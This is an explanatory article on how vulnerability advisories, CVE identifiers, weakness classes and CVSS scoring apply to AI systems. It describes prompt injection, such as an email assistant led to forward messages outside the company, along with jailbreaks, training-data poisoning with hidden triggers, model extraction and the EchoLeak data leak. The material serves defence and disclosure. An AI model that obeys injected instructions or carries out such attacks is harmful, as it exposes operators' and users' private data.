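# Security advisories and hardening guidance for AI systems supplied to customers

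## What a security advisory is, and what an AI system adds to it

A security advisory is a notice in which a supplier tells customers about a weakness in its product, which versions have it, how serious it is and what to do. Software companies have issued these notices for decades, and IT departments routinely read them, check whether the company runs an affected version and, if so, install the new one. Companies that sell AI models and AI products now face the same demand for information. This routine works for much of an AI system, which is ordinary software, but it works poorly for the trained model at the center.

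### The advisory cycle for ordinary software

An advisory comes near the end of a longer process. The *Practical Guide to Vulnerability Handling and Disclosure* (2026), from GCVE, an initiative for numbering and publishing software vulnerabilities, describes the steps. First, someone, often an outside security researcher, finds that a program mishandles a certain input and tells the supplier. The supplier's security team acknowledges the report, ideally within 24 to 48 hours, makes a first estimate of the flaw's severity, and tries to reproduce it. If the team succeeds, it also works out which versions and configurations have the flaw. Developers then write a fix, testers check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and the supplier releases the new version together with the advisory.

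Until that day, both sides usually keep the details private so that attackers do not get instructions before customers get protection. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, considers a programme for it essential for any supplier committed to its customers' security. The last step is for customers to install the update. The order can vary. If a fix is incomplete, the process starts again, and if attackers are already using the flaw, the supplier may have to warn customers before it has a fix.

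Along the way the flaw normally gets a number. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program authorises organisations to assign these identifiers, and many of them are suppliers numbering flaws in their own products. An identifier such as CVE-2020-29380 consists of a year and a serial number. With it, a researcher, a supplier and a customer can be sure they all mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the public record behind the number must name at least one product that has or may have the flaw, and should name the fixed versions. The organisations should also assign a number whether or not a fix exists. (Whether a weakness in a model deserves one at all is a matter of dispute.)

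Hardening guidance tells customers how to configure a system and its surroundings so that attacks fail or do less damage. A supplier can write it before anyone has found a particular flaw. The classic advice for a server is to switch off unused services and give each account only the access its work requires. Both steps limit what an attacker gains from an unknown bug. For an AI assistant that handles a company's email, similar advice might be to let it read and draft messages but not send them. Good configuration matters for as long as the system runs, whereas an advisory is usually no longer urgent once the customer has installed the fix.

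Whether an insecure setting belongs in an advisory or a hardening guide depends partly on whether it is the default. The CVE Program tells its numbering organisations to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, so they belong in an advisory. A well-documented setting that an authorised user later makes insecure should not count as a vulnerability, so the hardening guide is the natural place to warn about it.

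The case for supplying both advisories and hardening guidance with AI systems is that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to evaluate the risks of the systems they use, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) observes in guidelines for secure AI development. The Centre therefore wants providers to build in protections and make the most secure option the default. Where providers cannot mitigate a risk, it says they should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

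### The layers of an AI system

An AI system sold to a customer combines several components, often from several companies. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, divides the AI supply chain into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data, with different players in each. A finer division helps show which parts an ordinary advisory can handle.

The core of an AI system is its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how the model turns input into output. A training process, not a programmer, set these numbers by adjusting them until the model did well on its training data, so a security team has no faulty line of code to look for. To change how the model behaves, the developer has to train it further, and training that suppresses one behaviour can shift others.

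The system prompt is standing text that the developer or the operator (the customer that builds the model into its own service) supplies to set the model's task, tone and rules. Anyone with access can edit it in a minute, like a configuration file, but its effect is less certain. A program enforces a 10-megabyte upload limit in its configuration file every time, whereas a model whose system prompt forbids it to reveal customer records will usually comply, and attackers look for cases where it doesn't.

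Filters check a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. A filter that searches for forbidden strings is ordinary code, which a programmer can correct. Other filters are themselves trained models, so they are hard to correct in the same way as the model they protect.

The serving software loads the weights, accepts requests and returns answers. Like any other program, it can have a memory error or a missing password check, and the supplier can patch the flaw, assign it an identifying number and announce it in the usual way.

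An AI system may also include connected tools and data, such as mailboxes, databases, web search and programs the model can run. Each tool is ordinary software with its own supplier and patches, but connecting it to the model creates a new risk. A document that was harmless in storage becomes input the model may act on, and anyone who can steer the model can use whatever permissions the operator has given it.

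### Attacks on models and model files

In a prompt injection, the model takes text it reads as an instruction and obeys it. For example, an assistant that summarises incoming email might receive a message containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the injection has worked. Specialists call this an indirect injection because the instruction arrives inside an email, document or web page, not from the person using the assistant.

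In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards body, defines prompt injection as the use of prompts that produce unintended or harmful outputs, which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. A narrower definition that excludes them is more useful to an operator, because the two attacks need different checks. The victim of an indirect injection is often an honest employee whose mailbox the assistant can read, and checks on that employee's own requests would not catch the attack.

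In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious data in the training set so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. Developers who train on public data will probably discover the poison after training, if at all, when customers may already be running the model.

Model extraction means querying a model many times and using the answers to build a copy or an approximation of it. This leaks the developer's trade secrets, and can also leak those of an operator that has paid to adapt the model.

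Some file formats for model weights can carry program instructions, which a computer runs when it loads the file. Malicious code in such a file is separate from what the model has learned. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advises organisations to treat imported models as untrusted third-party code, scan them and open them in an isolated environment. It also wants developers to publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the genuine files, so that customers can detect a tampered copy. Conventional remedies work for this problem, because a supplier can withdraw the bad file, publish a clean one and tell customers exactly which file to delete.

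### Three forms of delivery

Where a layer runs determines who can repair it. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and the operator reaches it over a network interface. With downloadable weights, the operator receives the model as files and runs them on machines it chooses. A self-hosted or embedded product packages the model with serving software and filters, and the operator either installs it or buys it as part of another product.

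| Layer | Hosted model | Downloadable weights | Self-hosted or embedded product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Operator, who can retrain or replace them | Developer, through an update that the operator installs |
| System prompt | Operator, sometimes beneath the developer's own instructions | Operator | Developer, with whatever edits the product allows |
| Filters | Developer; the operator can add its own | Operator | Developer; the operator adjusts the settings |
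| Serving software | Developer | Operator, using patches from that software's supplier | Developer, through an update that the operator installs |
| Tools and data | Mostly operator | Operator | Operator, within the connections the product offers |

The packaged product is closest to the software that security advisories were developed for. It has a version number, and the operator has either installed the update or not.

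With a hosted model, the developer can change the weights or filters overnight without the operator installing anything, and the operator may not notice the change. It also isn't always obvious which model a notice concerns. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use Anthropic's Claude as an example in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI flaws. Claude comes in several families and versions, with different modes, and customers reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told them that fixing a reported flaw requires knowing the model, version and access channel, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Operators need much the same details to know whether an advisory applies to them. The CVE Program has a tag for flaws in exclusively hosted services, so a flaw can have a public number even when customers have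 nothing to install. The program's board members discuss the tag in We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags*.

With downloadable weights, the developer can publish a better version but cannot replace the old one on customers' machines, and copies may have passed to people it doesn't know about. The operator can also add or remove filters or retrain the model, after which the developer's test results may no longer describe what the operator is running.

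Many products mix these forms. A coding tool on an employee's laptop may be installed software that sends its requests to a hosted model. The customer has to update the program, while the model changes on someone else's servers.

### The ETSI standard and its roles

Because so many parties work on one system, suppliers and customers need agreed names for each party's role. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) provides them. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards organisations. It adopted the text on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

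An earlier version came out in April 2025 as a technical specification. CADE points out that national standards organisations have since reviewed and approved the text, which gives it a stronger status. Wired-Gov traces its content to the international guidelines of 2023 and to a British government code of practice on AI cyber security. A standard is not a law, so suppliers follow it by choice or because a contract or regulation refers to it.

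ETSI groups the standard's 13 principles into five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The standard covers systems built on deep neural networks, including generative AI, but excludes systems that academics build only for research and will never deploy. In ETSI's usage, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

Three of the roles ETSI defines matter most for advisories. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators embed, deploy or maintain it in their infrastructure, or do this for others as contractors. End-users are the employees and consumers who use it. Security information has to pass from developers through operators to end-users, who may never deal with the developer. ETSI also names data custodians, who control data permissions and integrity, and affected entities, who need not interact with the system.

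One organisation can hold several roles. A bank that builds a model and runs it in its own branches is both developer and operator. So is a company that downloads weights, retrains them on its own records and uses the result, because adapting a model is enough to make the company a developer. It cannot rely only on the original supplier's advisories, since nobody else knows what the retraining changed.

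The companion guide, TR 104 128, dates from May 2025, so ETSI wrote it for the earlier specification. It takes the provisions one at a time and suggests measures for four example systems:

- a chatbot that an organisation builds on an outside provider's hosted language model, for instance a hospital's assistant for health advice and appointments;
- a fraud detection system, which a mid-size software company makes by training an open-access model further and then hosts itself;
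- a language model provider, which sells access to a new model that handles text, audio and images;
- an open-access language model from a small organisation, such as one for legal and contract work that its makers release openly and pay for through support agreements.

The chatbot and the provider are examples of the two sides of a hosted model, and the legal model is an example of downloadable weights. None of the four is a packaged product that customers install on their own machines, so suppliers of those products have to work out their answer by combining parts of these examples.

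### Weaknesses without a patch

The ordinary cycle can fail for a trained model at the point where the developers write the fix. In ordinary software, a program might crash when someone enters a very long name. A programmer finds the missing length check and adds it, and after that no name, however long, causes that crash. The supplier can write "update to version 4.2", and customers who update don't have to think about the bug again.

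The model in the assistant that forwarded the emails receives the operator's instructions and the text of the message as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. The developer can train it on thousands of hostile messages, which may well lower the attack success rate (the share of attempts in a stated test that achieve the attacker's goal). But the test contains only the messages that somebody thought of, and an attacker can keep rewording theirs, so a new version may be a real improvement and still have the weakness.

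Switching suppliers may not help either, since some flaws affect many general-purpose systems at once, as Longpre and colleagues note. ETSI allows for this by requiring developers to provide patches "where possible" and saying that operators should expect some risk to remain whatever controls they apply.

GCVE's definition of an advisory already covers cases where no fix is available. The supplier should then say so and explain how users can reduce their exposure. For ordinary software, this advice is usually temporary until a patch arrives, but for prompt injection it may be the only advice the supplier can give for as long as the customer uses the product.

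## How a flaw in a model is judged to be a vulnerability, and how serious

Before a supplier can write an advisory, it has to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability. This is usually easy with ordinary software. If a stranger can open a file that only administrators should see, something is broken. With a model, a researcher might report that the same request, sent forty times, returned somebody's private data three times. Some suppliers would treat that as a flaw in their product, while others would answer that all language models memorise some training data and that nothing has gone wrong.

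The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a specific weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means someone can read or change data they shouldn't, or stop the system from working. The second half of the definition refers to conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". This is important for models because operators rely on many rules that nobody wrote down as a guarantee, such as not obeying strangers' emails.

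### NVIDIA's argument against CVE identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE identifiers should be assigned only to flaws in the software around a model. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and much of the software that runs on them, points out that a model's weights are a static file. They do nothing until a framework (the software library that loads and runs a model) reads them and an application sends requests. NVIDIA argues that proposals to assign a CVE identifier to a model usually describe a bug in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. It would assign identifiers for bugs to the software that contains them, handle tampering through supply-chain checks, and leave statistical behaviour to whoever designs the application.

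It offers two test questions:

- Has the model failed at its intended inference function (turning inputs into outputs) in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the issue unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA almost always places the vulnerability outside the model. An attacker who copies a model by querying it many times exploits unrestricted access or overly detailed outputs, and the application could limit either. When an attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data, the model is behaving as expected, so the system around it has to watch for suspicious queries. Jailbreaks succeed because the application doesn't detect or limit hostile requests. Malicious code can run when a computer loads a model file because the file format is unsafe, and NVIDIA assigns that problem to the framework.

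The argument relies on a comparison with blind SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A web shop is open to this attack if it inserts visitors' search text directly into a database command. An attacker can then type fragments of the command language to put yes-or-no questions to the database, such as whether the administrator's password starts with "a", and work out the whole password from the answers. The flaw is in the shop's code, since the database answers every query correctly. NVIDIA thinks a model is in the same position as the database.

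Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in that part of the weakness is in the model itself. Databases accept parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. A programmer who leaves a shop's website open to SQL injection had a safe method and didn't use it. Language models have no such method for keeping instructions and data apart. The programmer can restrict what the model has access to but can't reliably stop it from following the wrong instruction. A model can also be vulnerable while performing as designed. A program with a missing length check runs exactly as written, but it is still vulnerable because the result breaks a rule its users relied on.

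NVIDIA's second question is harder to dismiss. A CVE identifier is useful when a customer can look it up, check whether it applies and act on it. An identifier meaning "users can jailbreak this model" would not be useful in this way, because the models the customer might switch to can also be jailbroken.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for data poisoning. It accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may warrant an identifier, because the weights are a discrete file with a reproducible fault, as when a poisoned image classifier mislabels anything that contains a hidden trigger. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer to check where the data and files came from.

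### Red Hat's ratings and the line between security and safety

Red Hat, which sells Linux and other business software, rates flaws in the AI models it supplies. It calls a weakness a security vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, and it gives each vulnerability one of four severity ratings.

| Rating | What the attacker can do |
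|---|---|
| Critical | Easily read, change or delete other users' data, or perform a privileged action as another user, without any user's involvement |
| Important | The same, but only if a user does something |
| Moderate | Make the model unavailable through its network interface, or steal other users' data from the model |
| Low | Poison the model through hostile fine-tuning (further training), so that it produces wrong or malicious output |

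These ratings come from a technical analysis of the flaw. Red Hat doesn't raise them when attackers start exploiting it, so a customer has to learn about the attacks from another source.

Red Hat's top two ratings make sense only for a model that somebody has connected to accounts and tools, because a file of weights can't delete anyone's data or act as another user by itself. This brings Red Hat closer to NVIDIA than its practice first suggests. The two companies differ more over poisoning, which NVIDIA singles out as the one model flaw that may need a public vulnerability number, while Red Hat gives it the lowest rating, Low. That rating seems wrong for some uses. If a hidden phrase makes a coding model write insecure programs, the damage could spread to every product that contains its code.

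Red Hat also classes some unexpected behaviour as "AI safety", a category it associates with harmful content, and not as a security vulnerability. It does this when the behaviour doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability and falls outside the purpose described in the model card (the supplier's document setting out what the model is for).

Whether a flaw is a safety issue or a security vulnerability depends on the effect of the attack. If a user talks a chatbot into writing abuse, that is a safety issue, but if the same wording makes an email assistant forward a colleague's messages, it is a security vulnerability, possibly a critical one. A supplier that sorts reports by technique ("we don't accept jailbreaks") will therefore sometimes discard a report of a serious vulnerability.

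### The CVE Program's rules as they apply to AI

The version of the CVE Program's rules that took effect on 25 August 2026 forbids numbering organisations to decide whether to assign a CVE identifier solely by the type of technology. It has no chapter on AI, but it names AI and machine learning among its examples of technology types. The CVE Program (2024) presented this change at a workshop with the words "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" A supplier therefore can't reject a report merely because the flaw is in a model, but it can still argue, as NVIDIA does, that the behaviour isn't a vulnerability.

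Several general rules bear on that argument:

- If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, the numbering organisations should agree.
- Behaviour with no security impact should not count.
- Getting past a detection method that everyone knows to be imperfect should not count either, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
- An organisation that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the issue.

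The rule on imperfect detection covers many attacks on AI filters. A new wording that gets past a content filter would normally get no identifier. A bug that makes the filter stop checking after the first thousand words would probably get one, because it is a specific programming mistake that can be corrected. It is debatable whether the rule also covers a model's own training to refuse requests, since that training is imperfect but is part of the product rather than a detector placed in front of it.

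A supplier that is itself a numbering organisation gets the first chance to assign an identifier to a flaw, but its refusal is not always final. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have someone else assign the identifier.

The programme's AI working group has tried to produce more specific guidance. It surveyed its members on which cases deserved an identifier, and the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" that January. By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the CVE Board's minutes (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This supports NVIDIA's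 view of where to look first, though the group's claim allows for exceptions, and the board still wanted clearer criteria for assigning identifiers.

### CWE-1427, the weakness class for prompt injection

A CVE identifier refers to one flaw in one or more products. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names types of flaw, so "this product has an injection bug" means the same thing to everyone. Prompt injection has had its own entry, CWE-1427, since 2024.

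*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, reproduces the entry for this weakness and lists the vulnerabilities filed under it. The weakness exists when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. Most of the listed causes concern the application's design, its configuration or the way it integrates the model, but one concerns training that takes no account of malicious inputs.

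According to the class's guidance, a different class may fit better when the problem is a jailbreak, or when the prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. The email attack that worries operators most may therefore belong in a different class.

By early December 2026 the class had 32 CVE identifiers. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a similar listing, includes one of them for a flaw in GitLab's platform for storing and managing code that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab could name the fixed versions, as it would for any other bug.

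Another flaw affected Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding tool. Crafted content could let an attacker run commands in a subscriber's development environment, but only with certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon assigned the vulnerability number to its own product and listed the models as a condition. This is a sensible compromise between NVIDIA's position and its opposite, because the advisory also informs customers who use the same models in other tools.

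A third entry describes an unqualified library call in IBM i, an operating system. It has no apparent connection with language models and looks misfiled. Because CWE-1427 includes errors like this and omits indirect injections filed elsewhere, a count of its entries is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is.

### Three test cases

**A code-execution bug in a serving library.** vLLM is an open-source library that many organisations use to run language models on their own servers. Last Week in AI (2026) reported a flaw in it, CVE-2026-22778, that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA and the CVE Program would both assign this flaw a CVE identifier, regardless of which model the server runs. Other products that contain the same vulnerable code share the identifier, so an operator can search for one number across everything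 it runs.

The CVE Program allows, but doesn't require, an identifier for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. It forbids identifiers for general-purpose malicious code. A backdoored weight file could therefore receive an identifier if an attacker altered a supplier's published model, but may not qualify if the attacker uploaded a malicious model under a new name, since there was no legitimate product to modify. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that the programme has traditionally covered vulnerabilities and not malicious components, and that AI systems need a catalogue for such risks.

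The case for giving the altered file a number seems strong. A number would help customers find the bad copy and replace it, which easily satisfies NVIDIA's second question. Supply-chain checks are better at keeping such a file out, but they don't help a customer who has already installed it.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt injection that makes all the leading models ignore their operators' instructions. Under NVIDIA's second question, no single model would receive an identifier for it. The CVE Program's definition also weighs against an identifier, because it requires an instance of a weakness in a product, and a technique that works on every leading model is closer to a type of weakness.

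For products built on those models, the relevant programme rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If it can't, a single identifier covers them all. When the numbering organisation is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers.

Whether a product can be designed securely depends on what it does. An assistant that summarises public web pages and has no tools gives an attacker little to gain, but one that must read strangers' emails and also send messages may have no fully secure design. Suppliers such as GitLab and Amazon have assigned vulnerability identifiers separately for each product. This is probably right, because a single identifier for prompt injection would match nearly every AI product a customer owns, and nobody could ever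 close it.

The technique itself can still have a public record. AVID's *Database* collects failures of general-purpose AI systems, including jailbreaks that have no CVE identifier. Its 2026 reports include dozens of tactics tested on several models, with names such as "Haiku of Love" and "Police Interrogation Terminal". AVID separates such reports from "vulnerabilities", its term for recurring failure modes. Its current release adds no vulnerability records because the definition of an AI vulnerability is still changing.

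Even when a weakness is general, a supplier would have good grounds for treating a sharp increase in it as a vulnerability if the increase is specific to one version. Suppose an older version of a model obeys injected instructions in 4% of test attempts and its replacement does so in 40%. Customers can respond by staying on the older version, and the CVE Program encourages disclosure when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk.

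### How often flaws in AI systems get a number

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. A system of AI agents sorted them, with one agent proposing a category and another criticising the choice. The system classified about 1.57% of the records, roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About 1.05% of all records described traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in frameworks. Only 0.52%, fewer than 700 records, involved attacks on the AI itself.

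That two-to-one ratio fits NVIDIA's claim that real vulnerabilities are mostly in the surrounding software, but it can't show whether NVIDIA is right, because suppliers may already share its view and decline to assign CVE numbers to anything else. The sorting is also limited by the CVE descriptions, which are often a single sentence, and Maugeri recommends that later studies use the full advisories.

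Developers raise many more problems in their own discussions. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and from linked projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A search for words such as "vulnerability" matched only about 1% of the posts. They then trained a small language model on posts they had labelled by hand, and it found 312,868 posts about security, or 14% of the total. Of these, 320 (about 0.1%) were linked to a CVE identifier.

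The other 99.9% should not all be counted as missing identifiers. The researchers examined a sample by hand and found that 13.3% of the posts did not concern security. Among the 753 that did, the most common group of problems was incompatibility between files, libraries and systems, which often caused crashes. Few of these incompatibilities would meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Many threads can also discuss the same flaw.

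Nguyen and colleagues found problems with a model's outputs in about 11% of the posts in their sample and problems with its inputs and prompts in about 8%. The main remedies for either, safer prompting and content filters, appeared in about 4% of posts. The main remedies for exposed or corrupted data appeared in under 1%. Developers who report a weakness in a model often leave the discussion without a fix, which makes it harder to write an advisory that names a corrected version.

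Many suppliers also give researchers no way to report a flaw. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. Model suppliers did better, as only 8% had no channel and about half addressed AI. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

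The vendors that addressed AI largely agreed on which types of report to accept. The table shows how many policies placed each type in or out of scope.

| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

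The pattern resembles Red Hat's distinction between security and safety, though the counts are small. Google's reasons for turning reports away were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that full mitigation may be infeasible. Meta cited results that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI cited issues it can't fix directly.

These are reasonable grounds for not paying a reward, the subject of many of the policies, but poor grounds for withholding information from customers. An operator needs to know more about a weakness when the supplier can't fix it, because nobody else will deal with it.

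### How CVSS builds a score

Once a supplier accepts that something is a vulnerability, customers want to know how urgent it is, which an identifier doesn't show. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first. Most suppliers rate severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of judgements into a number from 0 to 10.

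In CVSS version 3.1, the base score has eight inputs. Four describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. Three rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, is "changed" if the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component to resources that a different authority controls.

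Each answer has a fixed weight. For damage, high counts as 0.56, low as 0.22 and none as 0. The three combine into one figure:

D = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The ease of attack, E, is 8.22 multiplied by the weights of its four inputs. For the easiest possible attack this is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The final step depends on scope:

- With scope unchanged, the score is 6.42 × D + E.
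- With scope changed, the impact is 7.52 × (D − 0.029) − 3.25 × (D − 0.02)^15, and the score is 1.08 × (impact + E).

The result is rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as Critical. A flaw that does no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability scores zero.

### EchoLeak, scored twice

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails, files and chats. In 2025 the security research group Aim Labs found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, that allowed outside text to manipulate Copilot into leaking that data without the victim clicking on anything. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, the flaw could expose anything within Copilot's reach, including chat logs, Teams messages and files in OneDrive and SharePoint.

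Microsoft scored CVE-2025-32711 at 9.3, Critical, while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, scored it at 7.5, High. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the inputs to both scores. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attack works over the network, has low complexity, needs neither privileges nor user interaction, and does high damage to confidentiality and none to availability. They differed on integrity, where Microsoft rated the damage as low and the NVD as none, and on scope, which Microsoft rated as changed and the NVD as unchanged.

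For the NVD's version, D is 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6. Adding 3.9 for ease of attack gives 7.5. For Microsoft's version, D is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657, which gives an impact of 4.7. Adding the same 3.9 gives 8.6, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.3. Changing one input at a time shows how much each judgement affects the score.

| Inputs | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| NVD's | 7.5 | High |
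| NVD's, with low damage to integrity | 8.2 | High |
| NVD's, with scope changed | 8.6 | High |
| Microsoft's | 9.3 | Critical |
| Microsoft's, with user interaction required | 8.2 | High |
| Microsoft's, with high attack complexity | 7.5 | High |

Scope accounts for more of the gap than integrity does and is harder to judge. The damage stayed inside one Microsoft service if Copilot and the files it can search count as a single service, but it spread if SharePoint counts as a separate system with its own access controls. Both readings are defensible. For an assistant designed to access other systems, Microsoft's reading, that the damage spread, is more useful to a customer because it reflects where the data came from.

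Microsoft has not always scored Copilot flaws this way. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later Copilot information disclosure flaw with the same CVSS inputs that Microsoft chose for EchoLeak, which produce the same score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists another, in Copilot's Business Chat, with the inputs that the NVD chose for EchoLeak, which produce a score of 7.5. Microsoft rated both flaws Critical on its own separate scale. The flaws may well differ in ways that justify the different scores, but a customer who sorts by CVSS alone would put the Business Chat flaw well behind the other.

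EchoLeak's weakness class has also changed. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists it under command injection (CWE-77), while GCVE now lists it under a broader injection class (CWE-74). Neither uses CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, so a search by that class would miss this well-known example.

### Where CVSS fits AI badly

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. In version 3.1, low attack complexity means that an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high complexity means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that works in one attempt out of twenty could fit either value. It seems to fit high complexity if each attempt is judged alone, but if emails are free and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends sixty has about a 95% chance that at least one will work. The supplier has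 to choose one value, and for a flaw like EchoLeak the choice changes the score by 1.8 points. Customers would learn more from an attack success rate reported with the number of attempts allowed.

User interaction is similarly difficult to judge. Suppose a malicious email does nothing until an employee asks the assistant for a summary. The employee has acted, but only by using the product as intended. Whether this counts as user interaction can decide between High and Critical under CVSS, and it decides between Important and Critical under Red Hat's scale.

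The harm also depends on what the operator has connected to the model. The same injection might produce a useless summary at one company and a fraudulent payment at another. CVSS lets customers adjust a score for their own environment, but most people see the published score. A supplier that provides only the model has no particular set of tools to consider when scoring. Version 4.0 helps somewhat by replacing scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to the systems behind it, and by adding an input for conditions that must be present before an attack can work. Amazon scored the Kiro Web flaw 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0, where it marked such conditions as present. One of them is probably that the attack needs particular models.

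Harmful content does not raise the score, so a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon but leaves every file untouched scores zero. This is consistent with Red Hat's definition of a security vulnerability, but a score of zero is not evidence that a model is safe to offer to the public.

Scores that predict attacks can also mislead because they can be high even after a flaw is fixed. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE lists EchoLeak at about 7% in November 2026, higher than 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had long since fixed it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

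### Scoring schemes made for AI

The security non-profit OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents (AI systems that can take actions with tools). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current draft to 19 March. According to Spektion, a security company, the user combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score with a second score for the risks of the agent, then applies a multiplier for the threat and a factor for protections already in place. The result should reflect what the agent can do and reach in a particular environment.

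This addresses the problem of connected tools, but scoring a particular deployment now depends on the operator, because only the operator knows which tools the agent has and what protections surround it. A supplier could publish a score for its default configuration, or the inputs operators need to calculate their own. AIVSS also starts from a CVSS score, so the awkward choices about complexity and interaction remain. Version 0.8 is better suited to comparing an organisation's own agents than to setting deadlines in a contract.

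Some suppliers have written their own scales instead. Piao and colleagues found AI-specific severity frameworks at four of the vendors most welcoming to AI reports. Microsoft publishes a table of severities for common types of AI flaw, and Google assesses impact and probability separately. Such scales can fit a supplier's products well, but customers can't compare one company's "high" with another's.

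### NIST's April 2026 change

For years the NVD gave customers its own severity score for every vulnerability, even if the supplier had already scored it, and added details such as a list of affected products. NIST (2026) ended this practice on 15 April. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), "Our ability to keep up is just not there," even though NIST had added details to almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The number of new CVE records had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before.

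NIST still lists every vulnerability but now adds details promptly only to priority cases, such as those that attackers are known to have exploited. It marks the rest as lowest priority. It moved its backlog of records from before March 2026, apart from known exploited flaws, to a "Not Scheduled" category. If a supplier has provided a severity score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own. Anyone can ask for one by email, and NIST handles requests as resources allow.

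Under these rules EchoLeak would probably have had only Microsoft's score of 9.3, and customers would not have seen the lower score of 7.5. The change therefore doesn't necessarily make flaws look milder, but it does remove a routine check on suppliers, who have commercial reasons to prefer a low score and, in AI, unusually wide discretion over the inputs. A supplier that wants customers to trust its rating should publish the inputs as well as the total, and explain each contestable choice in a sentence. Customers would have learned more about EchoLeak from one line on why the scope had changed than from the difference between 7.5 and 9.3.

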